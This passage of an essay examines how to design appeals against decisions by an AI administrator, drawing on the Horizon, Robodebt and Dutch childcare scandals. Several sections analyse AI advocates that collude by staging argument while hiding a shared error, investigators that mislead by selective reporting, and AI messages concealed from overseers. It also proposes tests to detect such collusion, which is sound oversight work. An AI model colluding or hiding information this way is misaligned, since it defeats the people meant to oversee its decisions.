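*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a similar advantage with OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 made $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Bargaining has no arbiter, and a panel might see through the stronger side's arguments when a buyer would not. But a client who can't recognize a bad price for a bicycle is unlikely to notice that their advocate missed an objection to a groundwater model.

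### Unequal AI in real litigation

Lawyers are already debating whether AI will widen or narrow these gaps. Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones (*Force Multiplier?*, 2026) think it could do either, depending on training, supervision and how institutions respond.

Early court data are not very encouraging. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million American federal civil filings. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT to 16.94% afterwards. In two large categories of case, the paper compared self-written complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with those that didn't. The AI-style complaints contained more legal citations and looked more professional, but they were no more likely to win, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

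That doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case, since people with weak claims may be more likely to use it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises another paper with almost identical filing figures for blaming the rise on AI while ignoring other causes, such as the economy, and for using unreliable software to detect AI text. Cohen-Sasson also uses textual signs of AI, but does not claim to have shown a cause.

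Polished pleadings evidently don't amount to effective representation. Law & Inequality's *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026) argues that AI shifts inequality without removing it, with poorer litigants bearing the risk of legal mistakes and courts and defendants bearing extra costs. A factory owner using a free chatbot might file a more impressive appeal against the administrator and still lose.

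### Two advocates of equal ability

If the owner gets the same records, budget and quality of advocate as the authority, the panel should be able to resolve disputes about the readings well. An advocate can search years of maintenance logs for the week when a sensor failed, and the panel can read the entry.

On the forecast, the panel must still decide whether a reply answers an objection. Often it won't be able to tell, but it will probably notice that it can't. The blogger who believed each book of pseudohistory in turn finally stopped after reading several cranks whose theories all seemed proven but contradicted each other. They couldn't all be right, so the blogger's sense of what was convincing had to be at fault. Two excellent advocates who contradict each other give the panel the same warning. The judges tested by Carro and colleagues also gained less confidence from a debate than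 from a single adviser.

This is probably the arrangement's greatest strength, since it doesn't depend on the panel working out who is right. A panel that knows it can't tell can order a borehole or rule on the basis of its doubt, but one that is confidently wrong will do neither.

When the dispute is over the accepted risk, each advocate can make sure the panel hears about the people its side cares about, and the advocates' equal skill should roughly cancel out. The panel then has to weigh the town's water against the jobs, which it can do as well as anyone.

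Both advocates may come to know the panel much better than the panel knows them. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* describes how Neal Katyal prepared for a US Supreme Court case on tariffs with an AI trained on every question the justices had asked in oral argument for 25 years. The justices have far less material on the lawyers who appear before them, and the court has been reluctant to use generative AI.

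### Advocates that share the decision-maker's errors

The simplest way to make two advocates equal is to give both sides the same model. Suppose the administrator runs on that model too, and assumed a gap in the clay because the model misreads a certain kind of old survey map. The owner's advocate misreads the map the same way, so it skillfully attacks the rainfall figures and the pumping rates but never mentions the clay. The panel sees a hard-fought contest, upholds the closure and has no reason to suspect an error.

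Copies of a model can be useful critics of its work, as they were in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. A copy that checks the work again can catch a slip, but it is much less likely to catch an error caused by a gap in the model's knowledge.

Using a different company's model to check the decision-maker helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, which is a problem for anyone planning to supervise one superhuman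 system with another.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well models from three companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, could judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been unrelated. At that rate, two models that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 5% of questions, instead of 0.6%. The second model would therefore repeat about three in five of the first model's mistakes.

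Six leading models provided as much evidence as about 1.9 independent judges on the same test, and adding five weaker, small open-weight models raised that to 3.8. The larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the six leading models alone, but the three models from different companies did better, at 93.3%.

An owner might therefore do better with a different model of similar ability than with an identical one, plus some cheap, dissimilar models to suggest objections. That makes equal ability harder to certify, because someone has to measure it instead of checking that both sides run the same software.

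### Advocates that agree with each other

Suppose that the owner's advocate studies the file and tells the panel that the forecast is sound. If the advocate would concede in 80% of cases where the administrator is right and only 5% where it is wrong, a panel that started at 50% should be 94% sure of the forecast. But an advocate that shares most of the administrator's blind spots might concede in 70% of the cases where the administrator is wrong. The same concession would then raise the panel's confidence only to 53%.

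The panel can't tell these situations apart by reading the concession. An advocate might also concede because it prefers that outcome, for example if both advocates are copies of a system that would rather keep human panels from interfering with AI decisions. Separating them would not stop this, because each could work out what a copy of itself would do without communicating.

Colluding advocates would do better to argue fiercely about rainfall and not mention the clay than to agree openly, since open agreement would prompt questions. Engels and colleagues' warning about debaters who cooperate implies as much. To the panel, the staged argument would look exactly like an honest one between copies that share a blind spot.

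Auditors could also test for collusion by planting an error, making sure the owner's advocate has seen it, and checking whether that advocate points it out when its opponent is a copy of itself. A reward for winning should also make collusion less stable if it motivates the advocates, because either one could gain by breaking the arrangement.

### A panel with an AI investigator

An investigator can take over the search for errors, though one objection is that a neutral AI investigator would have to be a truthful AI in the first place. The panel must then be able to judge when the investigator's report needs checking, which is easy if the report identifies a faulty sensor and much harder if it only gives a different forecast.

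The first problem would probably be omissions, which the panel would be less likely to notice than if it heard two advocates. Because only one AI speaks, the panel hears no contradictions that could alert it that the case is beyond its understanding.

Costello and colleagues offer some evidence on whether instructions can keep such a system honest. In a later experiment, they told the AI to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it argued. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were explicitly false fell from about 23% to 6%, and it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories.

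This is better than one might fear, and it didn't require a perfectly truthful AI. But people still moved 4.6 points towards mostly false claims after hearing mostly accurate arguments. An investigator could mislead the panel in the same way, by choosing which facts to report. It might also ignore the instruction if it had its own reasons to mislead.

In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This result is a reason to let somebody answer the investigator's report. But the correction came from the researchers' own AI, after they had told people that the first conversation had misled them. A panel, by contrast, would hear the owner dispute the report and the investigator defend it.

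The choice of model matters here too. Kim and colleagues found that an AI marking another's answers overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. Using a judge with a different design does not guarantee independence, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge tended to make the same errors.

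An investigator could help the panel decide how much risk to accept by listing who would gain and who would lose from each option. It could also make that decision for the panel by calling an 8% risk "unacceptable" in the middle of a factual summary. A panel that has learned to trust the investigator on hydrology may not notice that the word is a value judgement.

### An AI arbiter with a human last appeal

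An AI arbiter as able as the advocates could follow the argument about the clay. The humans' task would then be to decide which of its rulings to overturn.

Suppose the AI arbiter is right about 95% of forecasts and the human appeal body about 60%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 41% of cases, and the humans will be right in only 7% of those disagreements (0.03 ÷ 0.41). If the humans overturn every ruling they disagree with, accuracy will fall to 60%. The final appeal does not improve the forecasts if they always defer.

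The second failure is more likely, and it would be very hard to notice because an appeal body that almost never overturns a ruling looks the same whether the arbiter is excellent or the humans can't see its mistakes. Only outside checks could distinguish the two. Humans could still be useful on appeal if they kept to questions they can judge, such as whether a sample is disputed or whether the owner never received certain records.

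Several AI arbiters would be better than one, but not by as much as several independent judges would be. By Hossain and colleagues' measure, the three models from different companies provided as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Advocates could also rehearse against an AI arbiter itself, which Katyal could not do with the justices. Anyone who obtained a copy could test thousands of versions of an argument overnight and present the one that worked.

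Current AI judges don't reliably benefit from hearing advocates. In one of the tests by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before it read the debates and 78.9% afterwards, though a drop of that size could be due to chance. The judges were weaker than the debaters, so the result is weak evidence about an arbiter as capable as the debaters.

A stronger reason not to let an AI arbiter decide how much risk to accept is that someone would have to build in an objective, such as a maximum risk or an exchange rate between jobs and clean water. Cox argues that hardwiring an objective can prevent a machine from giving proper weight to doubt about whether that objective is right. Picking an answer in advance doesn't solve this, because it ignores how much is at stake if the answer is wrong. The appeal body could leave the 8% figure to the AI and decide for itself, from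 the beginning, whether 8% is too much.

### Who supplies the advocate or investigator

The government could provide the owner's advocate, much as it pays for defence lawyers. It already runs the administrator, so it could do this cheaply, but it is also the owner's opponent. Without any bad intent, it might choose a slightly weaker model, or one with the same blind spots as the administrator, and judging by Project Deal, the owner wouldn't notice.

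The company that built the administrator has a similar conflict of interest, because an advocate it supplied would win by exposing faults in the company's own product. If owners buy their own advocates, a large manufacturer may be able to match the government, but a family ordered to stop using its well won't be able to. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for inequality between people's AI agents, though it says neither is likely to be easy. One is a basic service for everyone, and the other is a set of rules that match agents only with others of similar ability.

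A public body independent of the authority could pay for the advocate and match whatever the authority spends on the case. That would also give the authority a reason to keep its own spending down. The owner could choose from models that had passed the same test of ability, none of them from the administrator's supplier. Different owners would try different models, so an error that one model missed might come to light in another owner's appeal.

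An investigator should answer to the panel, but the panel is badly placed to audit it for the same reason that it needs an investigator. The auditors would have to be independent of both the authority and the supplier, and able to test the investigator on their own files. They would probably use AI to prepare those files and mark the results, and an AI marker may approve mistakes that it would also make. Some of the test cases therefore need answers established by physical measurements, such as those from a borehole or a laboratory.

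## Challenges to automated decisions so far

Both models depend on access to the evidence. Failures in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands show what happens when challengers lack that access and courts trust machines too much. The software in all three cases was ordinary, and people could understand what had gone wrong once they saw the records, so the cases don't show how a court would cope with a machine that argues better than the court does.

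### Horizon: a contest with the evidence on one side

The British Post Office contracts with postmasters to run its branches. From 1999 it gave them Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If the branch held less, the postmaster had to pay the difference. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) explains that Horizon had no function for disputing a figure, and that a branch could not begin a new accounting period until the postmaster declared the old one complete. Some postmasters who could not pay, and did not believe the money was missing, signed false accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted them for it.

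The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 people, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Families have attributed 13 suicides to the false shortfalls shown by Horizon.

Until 2000, courts admitted computer evidence only if there was proof that the computer had been working properly (Harris, 2025). Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, a change that SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces to an Act of 1999. A postmaster who blamed Horizon therefore needed evidence of a fault.

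Fujitsu had that evidence in its logs of reported faults and its record of every keystroke in every branch, and the Post Office had a contractual right to see all of it. Some defendants asked for the keystroke records. As far as the Court of Appeal could tell, the Post Office had not disclosed fault logs in any of the 42 prosecutions under appeal.

The law already required prosecutors to disclose anything that might reasonably undermine their case, much as Frankel wanted all lawyers to do. But the Post Office was the supposed victim as well as the prosecutor, and it had publicly vouched for the software. In 2010 one of its managers considered an independent review of Horizon and warned colleagues that "any investigation would need to be disclosed in court". He added that any sign of doubt would halt all the prosecutions. The duty to disclose had given the Post Office a reason not to investigate,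 which is the main objection to Frankel's proposal.

Many cases were never contested. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, defence lawyers would have advised that a conviction for theft would probably mean immediate prison, while an accepted plea to false accounting would probably mean a suspended or community sentence. So an innocent person who couldn't prove that the computer was wrong had good reason to plead guilty.

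The guilty pleas and convictions then became evidence that Horizon was reliable. The manager who advised against a review cited the successful prosecutions as support for the system. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021) also connects the convictions with Horizon's apparent reliability. It concludes that the Post Office in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise.

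Even a fairly reliable system would not have justified that. If software got 99.9% of monthly branch accounts right, and postmasters stole in one account out of every 2,000, then 10,000 accounts would include ten false shortfalls and five thefts. If nothing else caused shortfalls, two-thirds of the postmasters with shortfalls would be innocent. A court needs to know how often shortfalls come from faults, which it can't learn from a general assurance that the system is "robust".

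### What the civil case forced out

In 2017 the High Court allowed several hundred postmasters to sue as a group, in *Bates v Post Office*. The trial about the software was thoroughly adversarial. The judge, Peter Fraser, records in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) that each side had its own IT expert, and that the Post Office applied halfway through to have him removed as judge, which he refused.

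This time the postmasters got the fault logs and many internal documents. Fraser found 25 bugs capable of affecting branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had lasting effects. He also found that Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the postmaster's knowledge, and that these would look as if the postmaster had made them. The Court of Appeal quotes part of a note, which Fraser dated to 2010, about a bug then affecting some 40 branches. The note listed the risks of the bug becoming widely known, including that it might give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies".

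Oral evidence also helped the postmasters. Computer Weekly, the magazine that first reported the scandal in 2009, quotes an assessment that two witnesses were extremely useful to them. One was a former Fujitsu employee. The other was Fujitsu's chief architect on the Post Office account, who was called by the Post Office. His answers damaged the Post Office's case so much that it attacked his accuracy in its closing submissions.

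Once they had access to the records, partisans did what supporters of the adversarial model predict. But it took a large group of claimants and a case so expensive that few individual defendants could have fought it. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* puts the Post Office's spending on the litigation at more than £100 million, over five times the roughly £18 million in losses that the postmasters were claiming.

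The civil case did not bring out everything either. For the criminal appeals, a new team of lawyers for the Post Office reviewed millions of documents and disclosed important ones that Fraser had never seen, including a barrister's written advice from 2013. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions. It upheld the other three because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's reliability. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

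### The inquirers who looked at Horizon

Before the civil trial, the Post Office had already brought in neutral investigators to examine Horizon. In 2012 it appointed Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, which concluded that the system could in some circumstances be systemically flawed from a user's point of view. The Post Office dismissed the firm in 2015. Investigators are not fully independent if the authority they are investigating can dismiss them.

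The Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, was more secure. Convicted postmasters began applying to it in March 2015. It took time to consider Fraser's judgments before referring the cases to the Court of Appeal, and it based its reasons largely on his findings, which relied on evidence that the opposing parties had extracted.

The public inquiry came last and is by far the largest inquisitorial investigation of Horizon. In June 2021 it gained legal powers to compel evidence. It sat for 226 days, heard 298 witnesses and disclosed about 2.3 million pages to the participants (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Fraser had to decide whether the software was reliable, while the inquiry could also investigate who had known that it wasn't. The inquiry reported in its first volume that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the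 launch that Horizon could produce false losses, and that a number of Post Office staff, some of them senior, knew or should have known.

Even these powers had limits. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, wanted to question Jane MacLeod, who had headed the Post Office's legal department during the civil case. But she lives in Australia and declined to give oral evidence, and he had no adequate way to compel her.

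Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July that the remaining five volumes were still some months away. They had not appeared by late November, when Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police had interviewed 12 suspects under caution. Police do not expect to have files ready for charging decisions until late 2027 or early 2028. Compensation totals over £1.2 billion, paid to 9,100 people, according to *We apologise unreservedly*, a statement from Post Office's chair. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether to change the law on the presumption about computers.

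### Robodebt: an inquiry that got the answer right

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, looked for welfare overpayments. It compared the income that recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual figure held by the tax office. If the two did not match and the person supplied no payslips, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that much every fortnight.

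A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count that A$1,000 as undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits and calculate that the person owed money back.

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first tier worked much like an inquisitorial court. The welfare department usually did not attend, so the tribunal member questioned the claimant, read the department's file and could ask for more information. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not establish a debt, because entitlement depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight and an annual total does not show that. The department had to show that a debt existed, and a claimant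 who had lost old payslips did not have to disprove it. Other members reached similar conclusions.

A judge-led procedure found the basic flaw within months, with no advocate for the claimant, but the scheme continued for more than two and a half years. Each ruling decided only an individual case. The first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers seldom learned of them. The department chose not to appeal to the second tier, which published its decisions and whose rulings could be appealed to the Federal Court. It recalculated the debts of people who won but kept averaging everyone else's income.

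Litigation eventually ended the practice, though the government tried to avoid a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and the government conceded that November that her debt was unlawful. In a later class action, the Federal Court put the total of unlawful debts at about A$1.7 billion, raised against some 433,000 people.

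The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. Although the Ombudsman was independent and could demand information, its report still left the question of legality unresolved.

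The Commission recommended publishing significant first-tier decisions. A new Administrative Review Tribunal took over in October 2024, with a panel for cases that raise issues of wider importance. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

### The Dutch judges who didn't investigate

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years, if parents could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the entire allowance. A parent who could not account for €100 could be billed €10,000. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications its staff should examine, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

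Parents appealed to administrative courts with powers similar to those of German courts. Dutch administrative judges can add to the facts on their own initiative, demand documents from the authority and appoint experts. They seldom used these powers against the tax authority.

Part of the reason was that the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, read the legislation as leaving no room for a partial allowance, which made the hardship irrelevant. Lower courts generally followed this reading. The judges also assumed that the authority had sent them a complete file, although it sometimes withheld documents that would have helped the parents. A parent accused of failing to prove a payment could hardly identify which internal document was missing.

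In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the authority could and should take proportionality into account, although the legislation had not changed. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), said that the administrative courts had for years helped sustain a harsh practice that the law did not strictly require. The government resigned in January 2021.

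In a review of their own conduct published that October, the district courts acknowledged that they had followed the strict line even though they saw what it did to families, and urged judges to do more to make up for the inequality between citizen and authority. A month later, the Council of State accepted in its own review that it had kept to its interpretation for too long, and the head of its judicial division apologised.

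About 70,000 parents had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The courts consistently applied the same mistaken reading of the law, so it affected almost every parent who appealed.

### The rights people have now

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

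The word "solely" excludes many decisions. Of these three cases, Robodebt's automatic debts would be the clearest candidates for coverage had they arisen in Europe. Human investigators and lawyers used Horizon's figures to bring prosecutions, and Dutch officials examined the applications that the risk model had selected. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exclusion somewhat when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

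Article 22 of the GDPR presupposes neither adversarial nor inquisitorial procedure, since it doesn't specify who gathers the evidence or who decides. The human who intervenes may work for the organisation that made the decision, in which case the challenge is an internal review with no guarantee of a neutral inquirer. If the person goes to court instead, the procedure depends on the country.

The Court of Justice strengthened the right to information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal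 data would have changed the outcome might be.

This fits the adversarial model fairly well, because the purpose is to let the challenger find the weak point and attack it. For trade secrets, the Court switched to a more inquisitorial approach. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the challenger may see. The regulator or court therefore has to judge the importance of material that the challenger, who is best placed to object to it, has not read.

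Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that humans make with an AI system's help. If an organisation relies on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess eligibility for public benefits, the person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't provide for a hearing or an arbiter, so the explanation could be used in an adversarial procedure, an inquisitorial one, or neither.

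Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier. The National Law Review reported that July that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It does not appear to have changed the date of Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act. But the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and the European Commission's original proposal also postponed the rules for classifying systems. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

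The factory owner would probably get little help from any of this. The GDPR protects individuals, not companies. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include orders to close a factory, and Article 86 excludes systems that serve as safety components in the water supply. The owner would have to rely on ordinary administrative law.

The panel could still use an explanation of the kind the Court described to work out where to drill. But somebody has to choose which inputs to vary, so an accurate explanation might leave out the clay.

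### Getting the evidence, and acting on it

Britain's adversarial courts first convicted postmasters and later vindicated them, so adversarial procedure cannot explain why the outcomes differed. The main differences were disclosure, money and the number of branches before the court. A bug that affects 40 branches is very hard to detect in a trial about one of them, because a single odd shortfall looks like theft or carelessness. Similar shortfalls at other branches using the same software suggest a fault in the software. An advocate for one factory owner would likewise need access to the administrator's decisions about other factories as well as the file on this one, and equality of arms within a single case would not provide access to those other decisions.

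The Australian tribunal and the Dutch courts both had powers to investigate, but they reached opposite results. Carney asked whether the department had proved the debt. The Dutch judges mostly accepted the authority's file and asked whether the parent had met the conditions. Powers to investigate are of little use to a judge who sees no reason to doubt the authority, and a human panel might see even less reason to doubt an AI administrator with an excellent record.

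The Australian members did doubt it, but their doubts protected only the people who appealed. This weakness matters more when one system makes every decision, because its errors repeat. If the panel finds that the administrator has misread an old survey map, every other order based on maps of that kind is suspect. Neither model requires anyone to recheck those orders. A ruling against the administrator could trigger this check automatically, and rerunning software on old cases is easier than having a department of officials redo them.

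These cases can't show which model makes fewer mistakes. They are famous because people eventually discovered the errors, and there is no comparable record of appeals that either kind of court handled well, or of errors that nobody has found.

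## Mixed procedures, the burden of proof and a fair hearing

An investigator can leave something out without anyone noticing. Opposing advocates catch each other's omissions, but they slant what they present. Courts often combine the two roles so that each makes up for the other's faults, and some combinations would suit an appeal against an AI decision-maker.

### An investigator first, then critics

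In the factory case, the panel's AI investigator could first go through the administrator's records, rerun the forecast and write a report. Both sides' advocates would then get the report and the records, and each could point out what the investigator had missed. If the report didn't mention the clay layer, the owner's advocate would gain by raising it. Facts that embarrass both sides, such as leaking tanks and ignored warnings, should come out too, because the investigator has no side to protect.

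The advocates can't correct a mistake that they share with the investigator. They may also argue mostly about what the investigator's report contains, so its first diagnosis would still shape the whole appeal. The panel could reduce that risk by asking both advocates, before the investigation starts, which assumptions they want the investigator to test.

Wang and colleagues designed a mixed procedure of this kind for Discord, a chat platform whose communities rely mostly on volunteer moderators. They interviewed five moderators and seven users, and found that moderators usually gathered the evidence themselves and sometimes contacted the accused without the accuser's consent. Users had little say in who reviewed their report, even when they thought a moderator was biased. Punished users typically learned that they had broken a rule, but not which message had broken it.

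Wang and colleagues would leave moderators in charge but let the person making a report choose which private messages to reveal. That person could then hide their own insults. As one remedy, they suggest that the moderator ask for a particular hidden passage and explain why it matters. The person may refuse, but the report then loses credibility and may fail. Another remedy is to let a bystander who saw the conversation flag suspicious gaps without revealing what was in them.

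Both ideas would work for an authority that wants to keep parts of its AI administrator secret. The investigator could ask for a specific part, and the panel could count a refusal against the authority. But nobody has tested whether Wang and colleagues' designs lead to better decisions. The designs also don't rely on answers from the accused, partly because online communities can do little to prevent retaliation. One moderator described two feuding users who had each made around 100 extra accounts. The study is therefore more useful on disclosure than on partisan criticism.

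### Experts under questioning

A court can appoint its own expert and let both sides ask questions. This avoids the loyalty that Murrie and colleagues found in experts who thought one side had hired them, and the questions make it harder for the expert to become a "secret judge". This arrangement works well when a question leads to something the panel can look up, such as whether the expert used the latest survey map. But if the expert and the owner's advocate disagree about how solvent moves through fractured rock, the panel will probably believe the expert because the expert is neutral, even if the advocate is right.

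Courts can also examine opposing experts together, a technique from Australia that lawyers call hot-tubbing. As HSF Kramer (2012) describes it, the experts take the oath at the same time and the judge chairs a discussion in which they can question each other. The lawyers can join in with the judge's permission. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, suggests in *Concurrent Expert Evidence* that an expert will find it much harder to get away with flawed evidence when another expert is present.

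English courts have had the power to order joint examination of experts since 2013, though according to the law firm Stewarts, lawyers showed little enthusiasm for it. The Civil Justice Council (2016), an official advisory body, sought the views of judges, lawyers and experts who had tried it, and concluded that it improved the quality of expert evidence, saved court time and helped judges decide. Law Gazette noted that it does not necessarily cut costs, and that judges vary in how much cross-examination they allow. Edmond, Ferguson and Ward report in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence* that later rule changes aimed to steer courts towards the judge-led version.

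The Council's evidence consists largely of participants' opinions, which can't show whether judges reached the right answer more often. Joint examination also depends on a chair who can tell when an expert has dodged a question, and the factory panel often couldn't tell. The panel could still ask two AI experts what observation would settle their disagreement, although the experts that Jiang and colleagues tested often gave the same wrong answer.

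### Lawyers who see what the challenger cannot

British courts sometimes hear evidence that the government won't show to its opponent because disclosure would harm national security. The judge considers it in a closed hearing, without the opponent or their lawyers. A barrister with security clearance, called a special advocate, attends instead and argues for the opponent.

The special advocate may take instructions from that person only before seeing the secret material, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009). This protects the secret but makes false allegations hard to refute. Suppose the secret file places a man at a meeting in Karachi on a day when he was at a wedding in Leeds. He could refute the allegation if he knew about it, but the advocate who has read the file can't ask him where he was.

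*Secretary of State for the Home Department v AS* quotes the European Court of Human Rights as saying that a special advocate can't do the job usefully unless the excluded person knows enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. In 2009 nine judges in the House of Lords followed that ruling for control orders, which restricted the lives of terrorism suspects. UKSC Blog explains that the suspect must be told at least this much, but need not receive all the details or evidence.

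The duty to disclose the minimum doesn't apply in every case. Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* reports a recent challenge by a solicitor whose phone the police had seized at a port. The judge held that the duty applies either in full or not at all, and that it did not apply to the seizure.

The fullest assessment is the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Duncan Ouseley. He found that closed hearings let courts try cases that they otherwise could not have, or that the government could not have defended. Under the older rules, a successful secrecy claim removed the material from the case, even if it helped the claimant. In one case the claimant won on appeal because the secret material rebutted the presumption that the government had acted properly. But closed cases were slow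 and expensive, and special advocates lacked training and support staff. His list of cases included no damages claim that the government had defended all the way to trial.

The UK government maintains that the procedure properly balances fair and open justice against national security, but special advocates have criticised it. One wrote in UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) that proceedings with secret evidence are inherently unfair to some degree, and that the aim should be to add no further unfairness. In 2024, according to Law Gazette, 25 special advocates refused new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects. McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, complained that the government took a year and a half to respond to Ouseley's published report and then rejected some of its important recommendations.

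In 1996 the US Congress created a comparable court for deporting alleged terrorists, but it did not sit until July 2026. A lawyer for the accused can see the classified evidence in only some of the court's cases (Vladeck, *239. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court*). At the first hearing, the defence argued that the whole scheme violated due process, and the judge refused to dismiss the case (The Daily Record, *Secretive US court meant to deport alleged terrorists hears first case*, 2026).

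Sometimes the lawyer who argues for an excluded party works for the court. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) gave judgment in a dispute over whether the British government must say publicly if it has issued Apple with a notice under its surveillance laws. The tribunal heard part of the case without the campaign groups that had also sued, and another part without them or Apple. In each part, the tribunal's counsel argued for whoever was absent. He acted as an advocate but answered to the tribunal, as an investigator would.

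An AI special advocate could examine an administrator whose inner workings the authority wants to keep secret, and it might avoid the usual ban on taking further instructions after seeing secret material. The ban is needed for a barrister, who can't forget a secret, but a court can copy an AI before showing it the file. One copy would read the file and argue, while the other stayed in touch with the owner. Through a court official, the first copy could ask the owner questions such as whether anybody has ever drilled in the north field. It could ask the same question about 50 places to avoid giving away which field matters. The official would have to control the wording, because a very capable AI might hide information in it.

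An owner who can see every record but understands none of them is in a similar position to the man with the secret file. The rule from Strasbourg suggests that the owner needs a claim specific enough to answer. "The forecast relies on geological data" is too vague, but "the forecast assumes a gap in the clay under the north field" might remind the owner of a driller's report in the company's archive.

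### More arbiters and fewer words

If one arbiter is unreliable, several may do better. The table shows how often a majority is right if the arbiters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently.

| Each arbiter is right | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 73% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 27% |

Voting reduces the effect of individual carelessness. But if an advocate finds an argument that misleads most people, a larger panel will get the case wrong more often than a single arbiter. Carro and colleagues found a modest gain from groups of three, on questions where debate had already moved judges towards the truth.

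Because a panel has several members, it could also test whether something other than the evidence is affecting its verdicts. For example, half the members could hear the owner first and the other half the authority first. If the two halves kept disagreeing in the same way across many appeals, the speaking order would be affecting the verdicts.

Length limits stop advocates from winning by writing more, as critics did in the Google DeepMind experiments until the researchers restricted them. They also keep an appeal short enough for three people to read. But a false claim may need fewer words than its refutation. "The model ignores the spring floods" takes six words, but showing that another part of the model accounts for them might take two pages.

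A court could limit argument without limiting evidence, and require advocates to say where the panel can check each factual claim. It could also give the other side extra words whenever a claim failed the check. This would penalise careless accusations, at least in disputes where the panel can recognise them.

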